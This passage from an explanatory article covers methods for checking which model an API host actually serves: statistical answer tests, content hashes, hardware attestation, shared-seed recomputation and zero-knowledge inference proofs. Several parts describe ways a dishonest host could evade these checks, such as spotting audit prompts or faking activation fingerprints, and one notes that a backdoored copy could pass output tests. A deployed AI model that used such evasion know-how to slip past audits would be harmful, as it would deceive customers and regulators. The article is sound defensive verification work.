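The researchers also gave the rank test and the equality test thresholds high enough to accept the same legitimate configurations. With short answers, 200 requests and a 10% share, neither test detected the main substitute for either named model. The equality test was at a disadvantage with only two answers per prompt, but it also detected nothing in a separate check with ten answers per prompt and shares of up to 25%. The older tests can still be useful to an auditor who knows the host's settings, as their designers intended, because a lower threshold is safe in that case.

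Much of API-TAIL's advantage comes from fitting the temperature. When the researchers fixed it at 1 and recalibrated the threshold, power fell to zero in three of the four combinations of named model and answer length. Access to the whole vocabulary also matters, at least for long answers. When they used only the 20 most likely tokens at each position, the detection rate for Qwen3.6-27B at the third-party host fell from 69% to 8%. An auditor therefore couldn't get the same result from the 20 logprobs that some hosts return.

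### When the host does not choose at random

All these power figures assume that every request, or every group of questions, has the same chance of going to the substitute. But routing may depend on the length or subject of a request, the customer's account or the time of day. Anthropic's routing fault, for example, affected some users repeatedly and others not at all. Results from short questions sent from one account at night may not apply to longer questions, other accounts or other times.

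A host that can recognise test requests can send them all to the named model while sending some other customers' requests to a substitute. The tester's answers then all come from P, so neither a larger sample nor a better statistic can reveal the substitution. Fang and colleagues warn that their estimates may not represent the host's overall traffic if routing depends on a request's content or on whether the host suspects an audit.

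Testers therefore try to use prompts that look like ordinary requests. The rank test and API-TAIL both use real conversations and send each prompt to the host only once. IRIS's prompts look less ordinary, since few customers ask for strings of random digits. Fang and colleagues' factual questions are somewhere in between, and the auditor can reword or replace them. Fang and colleagues also tried four other formats, including one with ordinary questions asked one at a time, and with each they detected every substitution they tested without a false alarm.

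Ordinary-looking prompts make it harder for a host to treat test requests differently, but they can't rule it out. The host still sees the account, timing and full text of every request, and the tester can't see what the host does with that information. Fang and colleagues state that their method gives no security against a host that recognises its questions perfectly. Zhu and colleagues have not tested their method against a host that knows exactly how the method works.

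In principle, a customer of an open-weight model could avoid sending separate test traffic by saving and scoring the answers it receives in its normal work, because API-TAIL needs only one answer per prompt and no correct answers for comparison. The customer would have to set the threshold using prompts like its own, since the published experiments covered general conversation, programming and mathematics. The results would then apply to the requests it cares about most. An outside auditor or regulator can't do this without customers' records, and one customer's records are weak evidence of how the host treats another.

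Even then, a pass only limits how large the share could be. If a company's test recognised every substitute answer and found none in 200 randomly chosen requests, the company could conclude with 95% confidence that the share was below about 1.5%. If the test recognised only half of the substitute's answers, the limit would be about 3%. At a million requests a year, a 3% share would mean 30,000 answers from another model.

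## Evidence that only the host can supply

An outside test compares answers, but matching answers don't prove that the named model produced them. Two different sets of weights can behave identically, as in the earlier example of the halved temperature and the doubled logits. A host that recognises test prompts can also use the genuine model only for those prompts.

A customer who only wants good answers may not care whether the host is running the original weights. It matters to people who rely on behaviour that nobody has tested at the endpoint, such as a hospital that depends on a laboratory's safety evaluation. Matching answers to 200 ordinary prompts would not show that the host is running the evaluated weights, because a copy with a backdoor could give the same answers.

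### The limits that led Cai and colleagues to hardware

Cai and colleagues use the same null hypothesis as the equality test, but apply it to every prompt that users might send, not only those on an auditor's list. They tried several methods that work from outside the host against a host that quantizes the model, answers some requests with a substitute model, recognises benchmark questions or withholds information such as logprobs.

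Besides the equality test and benchmarks, the study used classifiers trained to tell a model's text from that of its 8-bit copy, with 10,000 answers from each. Their accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.7%, no better than guessing, although in earlier work the same kind of classifier had told different models apart about 98% of the time. When asked about their size or precision, models answered correctly less than 5% of the time.

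Logprobs were the strongest outside evidence, but they varied somewhat between chips and inference engines, and a host can stop returning them. Logprobs for the whole vocabulary, which no well-known host returns, would reveal more. A model calculates all its logits from a much shorter list of internal numbers, so an auditor with enough complete sets of logprobs could work out the length of that list and notice when the model changed.

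Cai and colleagues concluded in 2025 that no software method worked reliably against a determined host, and recommended protected hardware. Hosts can supply several kinds of evidence, which differ in how much of a request they cover and whom the user still has to trust.

### Version names and content hashes

The weakest evidence is the model name that a host returns with each answer. The host decides what the name covers, and the user has to trust the host completely.

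A content hash is more precise. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code, and changing a single bit of the file changes the code. Nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same code under a modern hash function. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can calculate their hash and compare it with the one the host states.

Replicate uses such hashes as version identifiers and keeps old versions available under them. Abraham and Bucknall write that an evaluator who records the hash can later verify that the served model is bit-identical to the one evaluated. They found nothing equivalent at the other 15 companies they examined.

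A hash of a model's weights does not by itself prove which model answered a request. The evaluator can use the hash to request the same version again, but cannot see which files the host's machine loads. A dishonest host could accept the right hash, return it with every answer and run a cheaper model. To rule this out, the evaluator would need evidence that the host used the hashed weights to answer a particular request.

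Hashes still help guard against honest mistakes and against aliases that a host later points to new weights. A hash keeps referring to the same weights unless the host's software is faulty or the host lies. It covers only the files used to compute it, so a system prompt or filter outside those files can change without affecting it.

### How attestation works

Attestation replaces some of the trust in the host with trust in the maker of its processors. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that protects a program's memory from the machine's owner. Cai and colleagues describe how to build a model endpoint this way:

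1. The host starts a confidential virtual machine, a software-defined computer whose memory the processor protects. Large models run on graphics chips, so the machine also opens a protected channel to a graphics chip with similar safeguards.
2. The processor calculates a hash of the operating system's core, its start-up files and its start-up settings. This hash is called the measurement. The start-up files include a program that checks the disk, so the measurement also vouches for the inference software stored there.
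3. The inference software calculates the hash of the weights and checks that it matches the hash assigned to the model's name.
4. The software creates a pair of cryptographic keys inside the protected machine. The user's encrypted connection ends there, so the host can't read or alter the text on the way.
5. The processor signs a report containing the measurement, using a key that the manufacturer vouches for.
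6. The user checks the signature and compares the measurement with a value calculated from published software. The user also has to check that the connection's key belongs to the machine in the report. Otherwise the host could show a report from one machine and answer from another.

The inference software has to be open to inspection, because a hash of unknown code doesn't show what the code does. The weights can stay private. For an open-weight model, users can compare the hash with that of the published files. For a closed model, they can check whether the hash has changed, but they need someone who has examined the weights to tell them which model the hash identifies.

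Attestation can cover the weights, the inference software and the text that passes through the protected machine, if the host sets it up to do so. It also applies to every request on the connection, so a host can't evade it by serving the right model only when it recognises a test. The user still has to trust the chip maker, the design of the hardware and whoever inspected the software.

Cai and colleagues measured the cost with Llama 3 8B on a single Nvidia H100 chip:

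| Requests at once | Measure | Without protection | With protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wait for first token | 65 ms | 71 ms |
| 64 | Wait for first token | 68 ms | 79 ms |
| 1 | Tokens per second | 117 | 99 |
| 64 | Tokens per second | 971 | 943 |

A busy host would therefore lose about 3% of its throughput, a small loss for evidence this strong. However, the experiment used a small model on one chip. Flagship models need many chips that constantly exchange data, so the loss could be different for them.

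### Recomputing answers with a shared seed

A customer with a copy of the weights can recompute the host's answers instead of trusting the chip maker. Random sampling makes the answers hard to compare, because the customer and an honest host would normally draw different tokens. Token-DiFR, a method from *DiFR*, removes most of this randomness by having both sides use the same seed.

A seed is the starting number for a computer's random-number formula, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. Many inference engines sample by adding a random number, multiplied by the temperature, to each token's logit and choosing the token with the highest total. This method picks each token with the probability given by the softmax formula.

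In the example of Australia's capital, "Canberra", "Sydney" and "Melbourne" have logits of 2, 1 and 0. Suppose the temperature is 1 and the seed gives random numbers of 0.1, 1.5 and −0.3. The totals are 2.1, 2.5 and −0.3, so an honest host returns "Sydney", even though "Canberra" is the likeliest token. If the host returns "Canberra" instead, its total falls short of the highest by

2.5 − 2.1 = 0.4

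This shortfall is the token's score. Numerical noise occasionally makes an honest host pick a different token when two totals are nearly equal, but the shortfall is then usually tiny. The checker caps unusually large shortfalls, averages the scores over many tokens and flags the host if the average is too high.

The tests covered three models, with up to nine configurations each and about a million output tokens per configuration. When host and checker ran the same model, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The method detected 4-bit weights within 300 tokens, with an AUC above 0.999 over the part of the ROC curve with false-alarm rates up to 1%. Storing the model's working memory of the conversation at 8 bits was a subtler change and took roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

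Changes were harder to detect in a Qwen3 model that sends each token through only some of its weights. When the researchers allowed for honest hosts using different chips, the standard average no longer reliably detected a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. It also missed a simulated fault that chose at random between the two most likely tokens 1% of the time. Both became detectable within a few thousand tokens when the checker used the same chips and software as the host. A host can therefore make the check much more sensitive by disclosing its chips and software.

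The shared seed also makes cheating harder. In one experiment, a host with quantized weights adjusted its temperature until the average surprisal of its answers matched the genuine model's. Tests based on average surprisal then did little better than chance, but Token-DiFR still detected the change because the host also had to reproduce the specific tokens the genuine model would generate with that seed.

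As with *API-TAIL*, customers can use their ordinary traffic instead of separate test prompts. They can decide later which answers to recompute, so the host can't know in advance which requests to treat well.

Recomputation checks the weights, the input and the sampling of the output, as long as the checker knows the whole input. It also takes fairly little computing time, because a model can process a finished text three to five times faster than it can write one. Customers have to trust only their own copy of the model and their own software, but they need the weights, so for a closed model the developer or an auditor it trusts would have to do the checking. At temperature 0, no seed is necessary, so customers of open-weight models can already make spot checks without the host's help.

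### Fingerprints of the model's internal activity

A host can also send a compressed record of the numbers inside the model as it runs. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a record and reports that it detects changes to the model, prompt or precision. *DiFR* disputes this for precision, finding that TOPLOC's single threshold for all models misses small changes such as quantization. *DiFR* introduces its own version, Activation-DiFR, which detected 4-bit weights from two tokens.

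These records show that the named model processed the text, but not that the model wrote it. A host could write an answer with a cheap model, run the finished text through the genuine one and send a perfect record. The host could save money this way because reading is cheaper than writing, although *DiFR* argues that it would gain nothing because it would still have to run the genuine model. If the substitute costs a tenth as much as the genuine model and reading costs a quarter as much as writing, the host pays 35% of what it would pay to write the answer with the genuine model.

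### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

Cryptographic proofs require no trust in the host or its hardware. The host first publishes a commitment, a short code that ties the host to specific weights without revealing them. It then sends an answer with a proof that the committed weights produce that output from that input. The user can check the proof without having the weights. A proof that reveals nothing else about the weights is called a zero-knowledge proof.

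Such proofs were far too slow for large models until recently. In 2024 a system called zkLLM needed 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights, according to *DiFR*. Two much faster systems appeared in November 2026. One is FlashProve, which Anthropic built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives its main figures. The other is described in Solberg's *Sable* (2026).

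| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | Qwen2.5-32B |
| Longest text tested | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Computing time compared with ordinary use | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of one proof | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check it on one processor core | 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
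| Covers random sampling | No | Yes |

The computing times are not directly comparable. Anthropic used a popular inference engine as its baseline, while Solberg used his own engine, which handles prompts about 2.7 times more slowly than a standard 8-bit set-up. Sable took 92.5 seconds to prove a 4,096-token request, at a cost of 6.4 cents. Customers could save money by requesting proofs for only some answers, chosen after they arrive. If a proof costs 50 times as much as ordinary use, proving one answer in 100 would raise the total computing cost by about half.

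Both systems also require the host to serve a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary arithmetic rounds differently from one machine to another. Sable's version chose the same top token as the 16-bit original at 86.3% of positions in a test on Wikipedia text. On two benchmarks, whole-number versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 points of the originals. But a host can't attach proofs to the answers it gives today. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of 192 replies from ordinary software matched FlashProve's version at every token.

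Systems differ in what their proofs cover. FlashProve checks one token of a reply by default, and an optional setting checks every token by a looser rule. Sable checks every token, the random sampling and where the reply ends, so a host can't cut a reply short. The customer supplies a number that partly determines Sable's seed, so the host can't choose a convenient seed.

Users also have to get the commitment from someone other than the host, because a host could supply the commitment to a cheap model under an expensive model's name, and every proof would still pass. For an open-weight model, anyone can calculate Sable's commitment from the published files. For a closed model, an evaluator could publish the commitment for the weights it tested, which would let users check that the served model is the one that was evaluated for safety.

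Some researchers accept a less complete check in exchange for speed. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the host commits to all the intermediate results of a computation and then reveals randomly chosen parts, so a small change to the computation could escape any one check. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds for a model with 7 billion weights, compared with 388 seconds for a zkLLM proof.

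### Secret prompts, secret weights and physical access

A hidden system prompt causes a different problem for proofs than for attestation. Sable's proofs apply to the complete input, including any system prompt the host adds. If the host keeps that prompt secret, the user's check fails even though the weights are genuine, so a host that wants to offer such proofs has to publish its prompts.

With attestation, the host could put a secret prompt inside the measured files. Users couldn't read it, but they would see a new measurement whenever it changed. The host could include filters too, but if they run on a separate machine before or after the protected one, it can change them without changing the measurement. Putting everything inside would let outsiders partly check the component trigger that Abraham and Bucknall propose, since any change to a measured component would show. Users would then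 have to examine a new measurement after every routine update, and most would probably leave that to an auditor.

Developers of closed models also worry about leaks. Every Sable proof reveals a small part of the committed weights, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would allow someone to reconstruct all of them. He therefore recommends the current version only for open-weight models. FlashProve hides the weights but not the model's architecture, and Anthropic warns that the time it takes to produce a proof could leak information, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

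The most serious objection to attestation is that the host has physical access to the hardware. Nvidia says the H100's protection is not meant to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. A host is unlikely to mount such an attack to save a little money on a cheap model, but a regulator checking a company with much more at stake would have less reason to dismiss the possibility.

### What hosts offer in 2026

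Few customers can get any of this evidence. Replicate's hashes are available now, with the limits described above. *Verifiable AI Inference* (dcolley, 2026), an informal survey from May, names Tinfoil as a host whose attested measurement is tied to a commitment to the weights. This is close to the design Cai and colleagues describe.

*Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* announces Anthropic's research on attested machines, which is meant to protect the company's model weights and its users' data. A system can protect both without revealing to customers which model is answering.

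Ticong reports that Anthropic has released FlashProve's code as an unmaintained research prototype and has announced no plans to build it into Claude. Attestable, a startup developing a competing system, reports speeds of 53 to 77 tokens per second on a different model, but Infobae notes that the startup has not published its code.

Customers of open-weight models have the most practical option, because vLLM already accepts a seed with each request. A host that runs vLLM could disclose its chips, precision and system prompt and let customers set the seed, at almost no extra cost. Developers of closed models have a reason to go further. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report on a verification workshop, points out that proof of which model version is running would also protect a developer against tampering by its own staff.
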